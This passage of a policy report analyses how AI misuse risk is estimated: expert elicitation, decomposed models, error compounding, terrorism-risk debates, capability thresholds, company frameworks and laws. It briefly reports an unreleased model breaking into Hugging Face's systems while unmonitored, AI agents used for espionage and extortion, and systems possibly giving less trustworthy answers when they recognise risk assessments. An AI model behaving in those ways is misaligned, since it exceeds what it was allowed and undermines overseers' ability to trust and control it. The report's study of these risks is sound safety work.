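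A broad question makes experts build the whole model in their heads, and two experts may build very different ones. One might imagine an AI model that anyone can download, and the other a model with strong safeguards. Experts can misread narrow questions too, as most of the simulated experts in *Scalable Delphi* did with a question about ransom payments. But a narrow question leaves them less to assume, and the organizer has a better chance of spotting the mistake.

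A modeler could add the missing links, for example by making the number of attackers depend on how profitable attacks are. Experts would then have to estimate the strength of each link, and they might know even less about that than about the original factors. But leaving a link out means assuming its strength is zero, which may be a worse guess than any an expert would make.

People also tend to agree more about narrow questions, but this is a good reason to prefer them only if the agreement carries over to the total, and it may not. Suppose two experts agree on the number of attackers, their chance of success and the harm from each success, but one believes companies will fix the problem within a month of the first attacks and the other believes it will take years. They should give very different forecasts of the year's damage, but the model will give the same estimate from both experts'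 answers because nobody asked them how long the fix would take. The model's builders choose how to combine the parts, and the experts may not agree with that choice.

Supporters of narrow questions can answer that much of the disagreement about totals is only apparent, because experts who imagine different scenarios will give different estimates even if they agree on every fact. Fixing the scenario first removes that source of variation, so the remaining differences are about the risk itself. This is probably right when experts imagine different scenarios because they read the question carelessly, but it is less convincing when they do so because they expect different futures. In that case, averaging their answers covers more of what might happen than asking them all about one scenario chosen by the organizer.

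Breaking a question into parts is most clearly useful for finding out where the risk comes from. Experts who estimate the total directly can also give reasons, but written reasons seldom show how much each cause contributes to the total.

A sensible compromise is to collect both direct estimates and estimates built from parts, and to treat a large gap between them as a sign that something is wrong with the model or the question. SaferAI collected no direct estimates, so it can't make this comparison for its nine scenarios. The worm survey shows that the comparison would also need more than one direct question. Halstead and Righetti's model would have seemed to miss most of the risk if they had asked experts only about total damage, but it would have seemed to match the experts fairly well if they had asked only about the chance of a $10 billion attack.

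### Experiments with known answers

Researchers can test the accuracy of estimates by asking about quantities they can look up. For *Judgmental Decomposition*, MacGregor and Armstrong (1994) recruited 280 people through advertisements in a university newspaper and asked them about ten such quantities. They randomly assigned people to estimate either each quantity as a whole or several parts that combined to give the answer. The researchers chose the parts.

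They measured accuracy with an error ratio, which divides the larger of the estimate and the true value by the smaller. A perfect answer scores 1, and an answer that is ten times too high or ten times too low scores 10. These were the average ratios (geometric means):

| Quantity | True value | Error, whole | Error, parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circumference of a 50-cent coin, in inches | 3.71 | 1.82 | 1.41 |
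| Number of US presidents | 41 | 1.23 | 1.35 |
| Argentine immigrants to the US per year | 2,800 | 4.89 | 46.77 |
| US bank failures in one year | 4,004 | 10.45 | 19.50 |
| Area of the US, in square miles | 3.5 million | 33.88 | 1.70 |
| Circulation of *TV Guide* | 16.9 million | 7.76 | 10.96 |
| Pairs of athletic shoes made per year | 23.4 million | 19.95 | 15.85 |
| Car accidents per year | 24.1 million | 93.33 | 1.86 |
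| Pairs of men's pants made per year | 124 million | 17.38 | 10.00 |
| Bushels of wheat grown worldwide per year | 4.2 billion | 45.71 | 6.92 |

MacGregor and Armstrong had predicted that splitting would help with very large numbers that people are unsure about, because most people have little feel for a figure in the millions. Splitting reduced the error for five of the six large quantities and increased it for three of the four small ones. Only five of the ten differences were statistically significant. These were the reductions in error for the coin, the area, the accidents and the wheat, and the increase for the immigrants.

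The paper describes the result for large quantities as a roughly twentyfold improvement in accuracy. It gets that figure by subtracting one error ratio from the other and taking the median. Dividing the ratios is a more natural comparison, and by that measure the error fell by a factor of about four for the median large quantity. For the small quantities, the median error grew by about half. Splitting questions into parts therefore helped more than it hurt, but by much less than the twentyfold figure implies.

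The researchers also reanalyzed two earlier studies, from 1975 and 1988. In the 1988 data, splitting questions into parts cut the typical error ratio from 99.3 to 3.0 for six problems with large answers and wide disagreement. For five problems with smaller answers and less disagreement, it raised the ratio from 1.8 to 2.3. This pattern matches the new experiment, though the researchers slightly changed their definition of a large number after seeing the old results.

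Splitting the immigration question made the estimates worse. One group disagreed about each part as much as another group disagreed about the whole, so the parts were no easier to estimate. Multiplying them raised the typical error from about fivefold to nearly fiftyfold. MacGregor and Armstrong therefore advise splitting a question only if people can estimate the parts more accurately than the whole. They also warn about errors in the same direction. If two factors are each 20% too high, their product is 44% too high, but if one is 20% too high and the other 20% too low, the product is only 4% too low.

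*Uncertain Judgments*, a textbook on elicitation, cites a 1996 study by Kleinmuntz and colleagues as evidence that asking about parts produces better judgments. The study examined conditioned assessment, in which people estimate how likely an event is under different circumstances and how likely each circumstance is. For example, if an attack has a 30% chance of happening when a certain tool is available and a 5% chance when it isn't, and the tool has a 20% chance of being available, the overall chance is 10%. Because this is a weighted average, a mistake about one case affects only part of the answer. In a chain of necessary steps, the probabilities are multiplied, so a tenfold mistake about one step makes the whole result wrong by the same factor. The evidence for conditioned assessment is therefore only indirect support for estimating long attack chains step by step.

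Halstead and Righetti also cite a 2024 study by Gomilsek and colleagues as evidence that splitting a question improves accuracy in some cases. But they kept their own model small because of separate research on simple forecasting methods. In 2015, Green and Armstrong reviewed 32 papers that compared simple methods with complex ones. In the 25 papers that gave figures, complexity increased error by an average of 27%. This finding is compatible with that of the 1994 experiment, which Armstrong also worked on. Green and Armstrong counted a method as simple if the people using the forecast could easily understand it. Multiplying three or six numbers can meet that standard, but thousands of linked estimates would be hard to understand. Halstead and Righetti add that every extra part adds another choice for the modeler, and that readers can't easily check a long series of such choices.

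### Are the parts of an attack easier to estimate?

Catastrophic misuse seems to meet MacGregor and Armstrong's first condition, because the quantities are extreme and nobody is sure of them. Their reasoning applies to very small numbers as well as very large ones, but their experiment tested only large ones, using ordinary volunteers and questions whose answers could be looked up, so it can't show how well the method works for specialists estimating the chance of something that has never happened.

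It is much less clear that the parts are easier to estimate than the whole. Some are, such as the number of people with a science degree. But Righetti also needed the share of science graduates who would try to make a virus in a given year, and put it at about three in 100 million, which is far smaller than the model's final answer of 0.15%. Righetti gave reviewers a list of comparisons to help them think about such small chances, including the roughly one-in-a-million chance of being struck by lightning in a year. Even with that help, a reviewer could easily be wrong by a factor of ten without noticing. If the same mistake affected every group, the final estimate would be wrong by about as much.

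The worm model avoids such tiny numbers by using the chance that at least one member of a class would be willing to attack. The three groups' estimates of this chance for teams of ten experienced hackers still ranged from 4% to 90%, a factor of more than twenty, while the model's totals for the same groups were usually within a factor of ten. For that part at least, splitting the question produced something harder to agree on than the whole, as it did with the Argentine immigrants. The capability of the strongest state teams was much better suited to a separate question, since all three groups put those teams' chance of developing the necessary exploits at about 95%.

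## How far model results depend on their assumptions

A model can give a poor overall estimate even when the estimates of its parts are good, because the result also depends on how the errors in those estimates combine and on choices the model's builders made before they asked anyone for numbers.

### How errors multiply

Suppose a model multiplies four factors, and the 90% range for each runs from half the best guess to double it. If all four best guesses are double the true values, the result is sixteen times too high. If the errors are independent, that is unlikely, because some guesses will usually be too high and others too low. In that case, the 90% range for the product runs from a quarter of the best guess to four times it.

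Shared errors remove this protection. An expert who overrates AI will probably overrate it at every step of an attack, so the errors all push the same way. If there are n factors and any two errors have a correlation of c, then:

possible error in the result = (possible error in each factor) ^ √(n + n(n − 1)c)

The formula is exact when the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. If each factor could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction, it gives these possible errors for the result:

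| Number of factors | Independent errors (c = 0) | Partly shared (c = 0.5) | Fully shared (c = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.7 times | 3.3 times | 4 times |
| 4 | 4 times | 9 times | 16 times |
| 10 | 9 times | about 170 times | 1,024 times |

The ransomware model in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* has ten factors. In practice, errors are probably never fully shared across factors, but even partly shared errors matter far more in a chain of ten factors than in a chain of two.

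Analysts often test a model by changing one factor at a time. This shows which factors barely affect the result and so don't need precise estimates. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* warns that such tests sometimes show conclusions shifting a great deal across plausible values. But testing factors one at a time can't reveal the effect of an error shared by several of them. If a model multiplies ten factors, doubling any one only doubles the result, while doubling all ten increases it about a thousandfold.

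Some shared errors do not change a ratio. If an analyst sets the damage per attack three times too high both with and without AI, the ratio between the two risks stays correct, but the marginal risk is three times too high. This may be one reason the direct estimates in the worm survey varied widely on the size of the risk but little on how many times larger AI would make it.

### Who supplies the numbers

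SaferAI could compare human and simulated experts in only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies. The simulated experts' probability estimates were within 6% of the human experts' on average and never differed by more than 15%. Their quantity estimates were often lower, by up to 70%.

Three of the model's four main factors are quantities, and the fourth is the chance of success. If one person's estimate of each quantity is a little under half of another's, the first person's total will be a tenth of the second's, even if they agree on the chance of success. In SaferAI's comparison, the human experts' estimate of the increase in total risk was in some cases more than ten times the simulated experts'.

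Some of that gap comes from a minority of very high results produced by the human panel's estimates. According to Murray and colleagues, the simulated experts also doubted that solving every Cybench task showed an AI model would be very useful to attackers, since the benchmark contains only competition-style puzzles. That is a sensible reason for caution, so the lower figures aren't necessarily the wrong ones.

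Other differences count more clearly against the simulated experts. They sometimes estimated less uplift from an AI model that could solve a harder task, even though the question stated that it could solve the easier tasks too. Their uncertainty showed no clear pattern as AI became more capable, while the humans' uncertainty grew. They also agreed with one another more than the humans did, perhaps because their professional profiles were too similar. However, seeing all the tasks together may have helped the humans give consistent estimates, because they could tell which answers should be higher.

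One conclusion from the simulated experts already looks doubtful. In SaferAI's model of espionage by the most capable states, the AI of late 2025 reduced the risk, partly because the simulated experts expected AI tools to hinder the attackers. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes an espionage campaign, reported by Anthropic in November 2025, in which a Chinese state-sponsored group had AI carry out 80% to 90% of the tactical work. The case doesn't prove uplift, because the group might have done as well without AI, but the group presumably found AI helpful if it handed over most of the tactical work.

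Eight of SaferAI's nine scenarios rely on simulated experts. If the simulated experts understate the risk by the same factor in every scenario, their ranking of the scenarios would still hold. A comparison with humans in one scenario can't show whether that factor is the same in the others.

The estimates are also somewhat circular, because SaferAI's simulated experts were instances of Claude Sonnet 4.5, and Sonnet 4.5's own Cybench score was one of the two scores that defined "current" AI in the models. If an AI system misjudges what it can do for an attacker, that error becomes part of the estimate. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* adds that more capable systems may recognize when people are using them to assess AI risk, and may then give less trustworthy answers.

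Human answers are also an uncertain standard, because the result can depend on which human panel is chosen. In an earlier test by Murray and colleagues, the simulated experts closely matched one of two human groups.

### Curves and extreme losses

After experts give a range, the analyst must choose a curve to fit it. Halstead and Righetti tried two kinds for their estimates of attackers' capability and willingness. A lognormal curve has a long upper tail and can produce probabilities above 100%, which their simulation capped at 100%. A beta curve always stays between 0 and 100%. Switching between them usually changed the median expected damage by less than 20%, which is small compared with the 90% intervals, which covered a factor of ten to a hundred.

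This result is reassuring about the median, but two curves with the same median can differ greatly at the top end, where much of the expected harm may lie. The curves compared here were also fitted to the same answers, whereas SaferAI's simulated experts changed the ranges themselves. In the two scenarios where estimated risk fell, their narrower and more symmetrical ranges made the decrease larger. The width and lopsidedness of an expert's range can therefore matter much more than the analyst's choice of standard curve.

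Extreme losses are a harder problem. Suppose 99 attacks in 100 cost $1 million and the other costs $1 billion. The average is about $11 million, and more than nine-tenths of it comes from the one disaster. An expert who thinks of a typical attack will answer $1 million, with a narrow range. SaferAI wanted the average, disasters included, but acknowledges that people find it hard to account for such events intuitively. Its curves for quantities also have a fixed upper limit, so the simulation cannot draw a larger loss. Murray and colleagues think their method probably underestimates such risks and recommend modeling extreme losses separately.

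Doing that requires an estimate of how bad the worst case could be. Halstead and Righetti compared several estimates for more damaging versions of two computer worms from 2017, WannaCry and NotPetya:

| Method | Estimated damage |
|---|---|
| Letting WannaCry spread for 2 to 13 more hours | $6 billion to $3 trillion |
| Extrapolating from NotPetya's cost to Ukraine's economy | $408 billion |
| Counting only the cost of replacing computers that NotPetya could have destroyed | $25 billion |
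| Scenarios for a similar attack by the insurer Lloyd's | $85 billion to $193 billion |

The range for WannaCry covers a factor of 500 because a worm's spread accelerates, so each extra hour adds more damage than the one before. Halstead and Righetti think the top of that range, $3 trillion, is too high. Companies would disconnect their systems, the worm would run out of vulnerable computers, and a company that has already shut down loses little more when the rest of its machines are infected. They set a rough upper limit of about $150 billion. These are good reasons for rejecting $3 trillion, but they don't show that the limit should be $150 billion rather than $100 billion or $400 billion. The model multiplies its other results by the damage, so doubling the whole damage range would double every estimate of expected harm.

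### Indicators and the top of the scale

SaferAI's human experts raised their estimates faster as AI moved up the BountyBench scale than as it moved up the Cybench scale, but SaferAI used the two benchmarks for different factors. It generally used Cybench for steps that involve cryptography or creative use of tools, and BountyBench for steps that involve exploiting flaws in working systems. Experts may have expected AI to help more with exploiting flaws, whichever benchmark they saw. To find out, researchers would have to ask experts about the same factor with each benchmark.

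Murray and colleagues made a similar comparison with simulated experts. They took AI models with known results on both benchmarks and compared the uplift each result implied. The two estimates were always within 3.6 percentage points of each other. This suggests that the choice of benchmark mattered less than the different slopes imply, at least for AI models of that time and for simulated experts. The comparison tests only consistency, so both estimates could still be wrong.

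Benchmarks also go out of date. GPT-4o solved 12.5% of the Cybench tasks in May 2024. The best score was 82% by the end of 2025, according to the Epoch AI survey of forecasts. The models that broke into the UK AI Security Institute's hardest simulated network in 2026 are almost certainly too capable for Cybench to measure. BountyBench had much more room for higher scores when SaferAI chose it.

SaferAI's method gives the top-level estimate for any AI model that can solve the hardest task on the scale. A far more capable model gets the same estimate, because the experts weren't asked about anything harder. Once models reach the top level, the estimate is best read as the risk from AI that can *just* solve the hardest task. It might still be too high for other reasons, but it won't change as models improve further. Cybench would also no longer meet SaferAI's condition that a benchmark should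 still be hard for the best models.

If Cybench reaches its limit before BountyBench, the model could also mislead people about where the risk comes from. The factors tied to Cybench would stop rising while those tied to BountyBench continued to rise. A reader might conclude that AI's help with the steps tied to Cybench had stopped increasing, when it was still increasing beyond what Cybench can measure.

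Replacing the benchmark requires consulting the experts again, because their answers refer to particular tasks. New AI models may well come out faster than a panel can finish.

### Independence, defenses and access

Most current risk models treat their factors as independent, an assumption that *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* calls "rarely justified". SaferAI's shared benchmark scores account for some of the links between factors, but not all of them. Murray and colleagues note that more people would probably attempt an attack if it were more likely to succeed, yet the simulation draws the number of attackers and the success rate separately. The experts can allow for this link in their best guesses by expecting more attackers at higher levels of AI ability, but the simulation will still pair a high success rate with few attackers as often as with many. This makes extreme results too rare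 and lowers the average, because the worst outcomes occur when both values are high.

The models also hold defenses fixed. SaferAI does this because it thinks attackers will probably adopt AI faster than defenders, an assumption that seems most reasonable over a short period. Halstead and Righetti explain that the effect could change with time because AI can help attackers exploit a flaw and help software companies write a patch, but does less to make users install it. In data from 2008 to 2014, half of users took around 100 days to install patches. Halstead and Righetti think people now install most patches for widely used software within two weeks to three months, so they expect new AI capabilities to raise the risk for roughly that long.

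After six to twelve months, defenders may start to benefit from new software that developers have checked with AI before release. The assumption that defenses stay fixed for a full year is therefore fairly accurate at first but may be badly wrong later. An estimate based on it could describe the first few weeks accurately and still overstate the year's risk.

Murray and colleagues assume that attackers can use the AI's full abilities, as do Halstead and Righetti. Correcting for safeguards is simple in principle, but the correction should apply only to the risk that AI adds. In an invented example, expected harm is $10 million a year without AI and $50 million if every attacker has full access. If safeguards leave only a quarter of attackers with access, expected harm is $20 million, which is the original $10 million plus a quarter of the $40 million that AI adds. Multiplying the whole $50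 million by a quarter gives $12.5 million, which wrongly removes three-quarters of the harm expected without AI.

Even the correct calculation assumes that the quarter of attackers who get access are typical. Safeguards will prevent much less harm than calculated if these attackers are the most skilled and cause most of the damage, and more if they are mostly people who would fail anyway.

### Thin records and missing scenarios

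Halstead and Righetti base their historical estimate on two worm attacks between 2009 and 2025 that each caused at least $1 billion in damage. They infer that the chance of such an attack is about 13% a year. But two events in seventeen years are compatible with a long-run rate anywhere from about one every seventy years to two every five years. Even that range assumes the attacks were independent, although both happened in 2017 and used attack tools from the same leak, so one could reasonably count them as a single event.

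The damage records are also unreliable. One published dataset lists the cost of two earlier worms, SoBig and MyDoom, as $65 billion and $67 billion. Because nobody can check how the original sources calculated these figures, Halstead and Righetti consider them far too high. They estimate that even NotPetya cost only about $10 billion.

SaferAI's baseline may include some attackers who had a little help from AI. Its data mostly come from before attackers used AI widely, but GPT-4o could already solve a few Cybench tasks in 2024. Any such help would make the baseline too high and the estimated uplift too low. This problem will grow, and *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* suggests that researchers may eventually be able to measure uplift only through trials with recruited participants.

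Murray and colleagues propose checking a model against later records. If the model predicts that AI will increase damage tenfold, and yearly figures collected by a consistent method show no effect, then something in the model is probably wrong. The check would work only for large effects, because ransom payments and recovery costs vary so much from year to year that an increase of 30% could easily go unnoticed.

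A model can also leave out whole routes to harm. Bayesian networks often include a "leak" term, a small probability that an event happens in a way the diagram doesn't show. Murray and colleagues set this term to zero for simplicity, so an attacker in their model can never succeed by a method that nobody listed. SaferAI also excluded attacks on critical infrastructure by amateurs because it considered them unrealistic, but AI might create risk by making such attacks realistic. Jackson and colleagues describe a criminal with limited technical skill who used an AI agent to steal data from 17 organizations in a month and demand payment.

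SaferAI acknowledges that its method struggles with attacks that amateurs never attempt today. The baseline for these attacks is zero, and multiplying it by any uplift still gives zero. Someone would have to estimate the new number of attackers directly, with no historical figure to start from.

Models can also leave out harms within the scenarios they cover. One of SaferAI's models covers criminals who steal and sell login details. Buyers can use these details in many ways, but the model counts only the harm from ransomware. Halstead and Righetti likewise cover only worms that damage data, leaving out those that steal secrets, break physical equipment or alter their own code after release. All these omissions lower the estimate of total risk, while assuming fixed defenses and full access tends to raise it. Nobody knows which effect is larger, so we can't assume they cancel out.

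### What direct estimates avoid

An expert who gives one overall estimate can avoid assuming that the factors are independent, that defenses stay fixed or that the list of attacks is complete. But the expert may still make all three assumptions without noticing, for instance by picturing one familiar attack.

Direct estimates share the other problems. The historical records are just as thin, extreme losses are just as hard to imagine, and two panels can give very different answers. Access to the AI model matters just as much, so respondents to the worm survey were told to assume that anyone could download the model and use it without safeguards.

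Direct estimates can also depend on the limit of a benchmark. The 2025 biorisk survey covered AI that matched the best of five teams of virologists, a level that AI soon reached. It had no question about a model that outperformed every virologist by a wide margin, so it can't show how much more dangerous such a model would be.

### The dispute over terrorism risk models

Researchers argued about a similar use of probabilities well before they began estimating AI uplift. In 2006 the US Department of Homeland Security completed a bioterrorism risk assessment based on an event tree, a branching diagram with a probability for each branch. Some branches represented terrorists' choices, such as which weapon to use, and experts assigned them probabilities much as an engineer estimates the chance that a valve will stick.

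In *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008), the US National Research Council reviewed the department's assessment of bioterrorism risk and advised against basing decisions on it until the problems the council found were fixed. One of the council's main criticisms was that terrorists, unlike mechanical parts, can observe the defenses and change their plans.

An invented example shows why this matters. An attacker can choose between two targets. An attack on either has a 50% chance of success and would cause $100 million of harm. Experts correctly judge that the attacker has an 80% chance of choosing the first target. The defender can afford either to cut the chance of success at the first target to 10% or to cut it to 30% at both. The table gives the expected harm per attack:

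| Defender's choice | If the 80% stays fixed | If the attacker picks the weaker target |
|---|---|---|
| No new protection | $50 million | $50 million |
| Protect only the first target | $18 million | $50 million |
| Protect both targets | $30 million | $30 million |

If the experts' 80% probability is held fixed, protecting only the first target looks best. But if the attacker notices and switches to the second target, the money spent on the first achieves nothing, and protecting both would have been better. In that case, the experts' estimate was accurate when they gave it but stopped being accurate because the defender acted on it.

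The council recommended models that treat terrorists as intelligent people pursuing their own goals. In a defender-attacker-defender model, the defender invests first, the attacker sees that investment and picks the most attractive option, and the defender then responds to the attack. *Intelligent Adversary Risk Analysis* (Parnell, Smith and Moxley, 2010) applies this model to a bioterrorism example with made-up data.

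In *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk*, Ezell, Bennett and colleagues (2010) defended the use of probabilities and argued that no single method was likely to be enough. A terrorist's choice may be deliberate, but the defender is still uncertain about it, and a probability is a reasonable way to express that uncertainty. Models of a calculating attacker have to assume what the attacker wants and knows, which the defender may not know either.

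In the example, experts could give new estimates for each possible defense. Suppose they think the attacker has only a 30% chance of choosing the first target once it is better protected. Expected harm if only that target is protected is then $38 million, and the event tree correctly favors protecting both. So an event tree can handle an attacker who adapts, provided the experts anticipate the change and revise their estimates for every option. With many targets and defenses, that would take a lot of work.

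Brown and Cox (2011) further argue in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* that even unbiased, perfectly calibrated experts can mislead a defender, because the attacker may have different information. Suppose that, given what the defender knows, each of ten possible attacks independently has a 10% chance of working. An attacker who can find out in advance which ones work will choose one of those, and there is a 65% chance that at least one does. The defender's estimate for each attack is well calibrated, but 10% greatly understates the attacker's chance of finding one that works.

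Brown and Cox suggested robust decision analysis, a method for finding defenses that work reasonably well across many possible attackers instead of the best defense against one set of probabilities. The method doesn't produce a single estimate of risk, so it would be more useful for choosing safeguards than for reporting the expected harm from a new AI model.

The objection applies less to some uplift models, such as those of email fraud. Thousands of criminals already send fraudulent emails, and the historical success rate includes their reactions to past defenses. That rate is a reasonable starting point for next year unless defenses suddenly improve, as they did in Halstead and Righetti's history of worms. Of 17 major attacks between 1998 and 2023, 13 happened by the end of 2004. Microsoft and others then made worms much harder to spread, and only four more followed. A forecast based on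 the earlier rate would have been far too high.

A few capable attackers who can study their options are harder to represent with a fixed probability, so the objection is strongest for states and organized terrorist groups. It is weaker for Righetti's model of lone attackers, who are less likely to know much about the defenses against them, although even they could switch to an easier plan.

A quantitative model with fixed probabilities may be good enough to forecast the harm from a new AI model over the next few months, but using it to choose defenses is riskier. Murray and colleagues propose this among other uses, and suggest concentrating resources on the steps where attackers most often fail. If attackers can find a way around a strengthened step, the benefit will be smaller than the quantitative model predicts. Similarly, safeguards on one company's AI model may prevent little harm if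 attackers can switch to another that is nearly as good.

Brown and Cox's point about information also applies when researchers use trial results. Someone considering an attack can easily try an AI model and give up if it doesn't help. Those who continue tend to be the people it helps most, so their success rate may be higher than the average in a trial that assigned volunteers at random.

A Bayesian network of the kind Jackson and colleagues propose can include defenses as factors, so an analyst can change them and see the effect. But *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* points out that the arrows in such a network can't form a loop, so a standard network can't show attackers and defenders responding to each other. Researchers could repeat the network for each month, with one month's attacks affecting the next month's defenses. They would then need estimates of how quickly each side reacts,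 and there is even less evidence about that than about the factors already in the models.

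## What each method offers to developers and regulators

A developer with a new AI model must decide whether to release it, which safeguards to require, what to test next and what to tell regulators. The four methods contribute different things:

| Decision | Direct estimate | Pathway model | Uplift trial | Red-team exercise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether to release | A quick overall view, including worries that no test covers | Expected harm to compare with a limit | Whether a certain kind of person does better with AI | Proof that a particular attack is possible |
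| Which safeguards to require | Experts' views on which measures would work | The risk factors that add the most harm | The kinds of user who gain the most | The time it takes to get past existing safeguards |
| What to test next | Points on which experts disagree | The uncertain values that change the result most | The steps where people get stuck | Routes that nobody had considered |
| What to tell a regulator | A conclusion with reasons | Assumptions that the regulator can change | A measured result that others can try to repeat | A demonstrated weakness, or a record of failed attempts |

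A trial like Active Site's takes too long for most release decisions, so developers start with quicker tests. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes automated tests that can help rule out a dangerous ability. A model that passes them may still lack the ability, so the company then looks at evidence such as red-teaming by experts and expensive outside evaluations. It also treats the result of one round of testing as a lower bound, because users may later find ways to get more out of the same model. A model that narrowly fails a test today might pass it in three months with better tools, so failing helps rule out the ability only if the test is easy enough to leave a margin for such improvement.

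A rough estimate can be enough to choose a safeguard. Suppose a safeguard costs $10 million a year and removes at least 60% of the harm that AI adds. It is worth the money if AI adds more than about $17 million of harm a year, even if the exact figure is uncertain.

A developer deciding what to test next will sometimes learn more by testing a smaller source of uncertainty that an experiment can narrow down than by pursuing the largest one. In a bioterrorism model, for example, the number of people who would attempt an attack may matter more than any other factor, but no laboratory test can measure it.

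### Capability thresholds and risk thresholds

Thresholds for an AI model can be based on what it can do (capability thresholds) or on how much harm is likely to result (risk thresholds). In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung recommend using both. In their view, risk thresholds are more principled because they directly define how much risk is too much, but they are harder to evaluate reliably. They therefore suggest that companies first set risk thresholds, use these to work out capability thresholds, and rely mainly on the capability thresholds for decisions.

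For example, suppose a regulator will accept at most $20 million a year in added expected harm. If there are two attempts a year and each success would cost $1 billion, the regulator can accept AI raising the chance of success by at most one percentage point. If experts think that one in ten people who complete the hardest laboratory task would also complete the attack, safeguards should start when AI raises the success rate on that task by 10 percentage points.

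The capability threshold is only as reliable as that last judgment. If the experts had said one in two, the threshold would be 2 percentage points, a difference that a trial of 150 people would almost certainly miss. If they had said one in a hundred, it would be 100 percentage points, and AI would have to raise the success rate from 0% to 100% to reach it.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, compares four types of threshold. Compute thresholds, based on the amount of computation used in training, are the easiest to measure but a poor guide to danger. Outcome thresholds describe a specific harmful event and the AI model's contribution to it, but realistic scenarios are hard to define and test. The forum finds that companies mostly use capability thresholds for cyber risk, as a compromise between what they can measure and what they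 care about. But it acknowledges that many of these thresholds depend on words such as "significant", "meaningful" or "material", which developers must define for themselves.

Jackson and colleagues want thresholds to be quantitative so that people can see when a model is approaching one. For example, a company can report that a model is halfway to a 10-point limit, but not to a limit defined only as "meaningful". They found that many existing cyber thresholds rested only on benchmarks or narrow scenarios. In January 2026, some developers, including Nvidia and Cohere, acknowledged cyber risk without specifying any threshold for it.

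The case for capability thresholds is strong as long as estimates of total risk differ tenfold between panels. Koessler and colleagues recommend that companies first state what level of risk a threshold should represent. But most companies publish capability thresholds without doing this, so outsiders can't tell whether a threshold is in the right place.

### Numbers and judgment in company frameworks

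OpenAI now has two overlapping frameworks. The Preparedness Framework contains the "High" and "Critical" thresholds, and a model that reaches "Critical" needs safeguards during development, even if the company does not plan to release it. The *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company meets its legal obligations. OpenAI (2026) published it in May and described the Preparedness Framework as still the foundation of its approach.

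In the newer framework, OpenAI says it estimates the probability and severity of harm from cyberattacks and from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It describes its risk tiers as a way to quantify capabilities, but the tiers contain no success rates, probabilities or amounts of damage. The middle tier for weapons has the same wording as the "High" threshold, and its only number is the baseline year, 2021. The final decision on whether a model has reached a threshold reflects "a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". If OpenAI can't rule out that a model has crossed a threshold, it may treat the model as having crossed it.

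Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 3.4, effective July 2026) is similar. Its threshold for new chemical and biological weapons specifies the attacker (a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programs), the harm (comparable to COVID-19 or worse) and the baseline (a world with only the best AI models of 2023). But the standard of safety is a "strong argument" that attackers won't become "significantly more likely" to cause such harm. If the annual chance of an attack rose from 0.1% to 0.2%, readers could disagree about whether the increase was significant, because the risk would have doubled but risen by only 0.1 percentage points.

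Anthropic's thresholds are more numerical for AI that automates AI research. One of them is a model that could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. Anthropic can measure its own staff and budgets much more easily than attackers' chances of success. But Anthropic (2026) conceded in February that showing a model had not reached an earlier version of this threshold required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

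The policy also requires Risk Reports, which cover threats and safeguards as well as capabilities. Anthropic's summary of the change describes reports that "quantify risk", but the policy's introduction says the reports will assess the overall level of risk, which can be done without a number.

Google DeepMind's wording comes closest to a risk threshold. Version 3.0 of its framework sets the cyber threshold at enough uplift for "additional expected harm at severe scale", as Jackson and colleagues record. A pathway model calculates expected harm, and "additional" means the threshold concerns marginal risk. But the threshold gives no figure for "severe", so even a perfect estimate wouldn't settle whether an AI model had crossed it.

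Underestimating a model's capabilities can also leave it without the safeguards it needs. In July 2026, during testing, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI was not monitoring the model because it had underestimated what the model could do. In August OpenAI announced that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, most of which dated from 2023.

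OpenAI is also moving toward safety cases, which require the developer to argue that risk is low instead of waiting for evidence that it is high. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, proposed requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that they would be hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

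In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out how the company handles models from training to release. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on the document, describes a safety review of the model and its safeguards before the model moves from research to staff use, and another before release. If the evidence is insufficient, OpenAI may stop training or withhold the model.

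This gives safety evidence a clear role in decisions, but it doesn't require a numerical estimate of misuse uplift. The September guidelines mainly concern whether a model in training will misbehave, not how much it would help an attacker. A safety case can include an uplift model, as the example by Clymer and colleagues did, or it can rely entirely on qualitative arguments.

### What the laws require

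The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice has the most explicit requirements, but a developer can comply without publishing any probabilities. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to model each systemic risk and to estimate the probability and severity of harm with state-of-the-art methods. They may express the estimate as a probability distribution, a cell in a risk matrix or a single word such as "moderate". They also agree to define measurable risk tiers based on capabilities, to which they may add risk estimates.

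Signing the Code is voluntary, but it is one way to show compliance with the EU AI Act, which is binding. The European Commission can enforce the Act's rules for these models from August 2026.

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 1, 2026. According to TensorFeed, it covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its heaviest duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Those developers must publish and follow a framework that explains how they set and assess their capability thresholds, but the law doesn't require a particular method.

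A risk threshold needs both a size and a probability, but SB 53's definition of a catastrophe gives only the size. The incident must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage. The risk of it must also be "foreseeable and material", but the definition doesn't specify whether a chance of one in a thousand is material.

The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. This should deter deception, but it may also make companies less willing to publish numerical estimates, because a prosecutor has more to examine in an estimate of 0.2% than in a statement that the risk is low.

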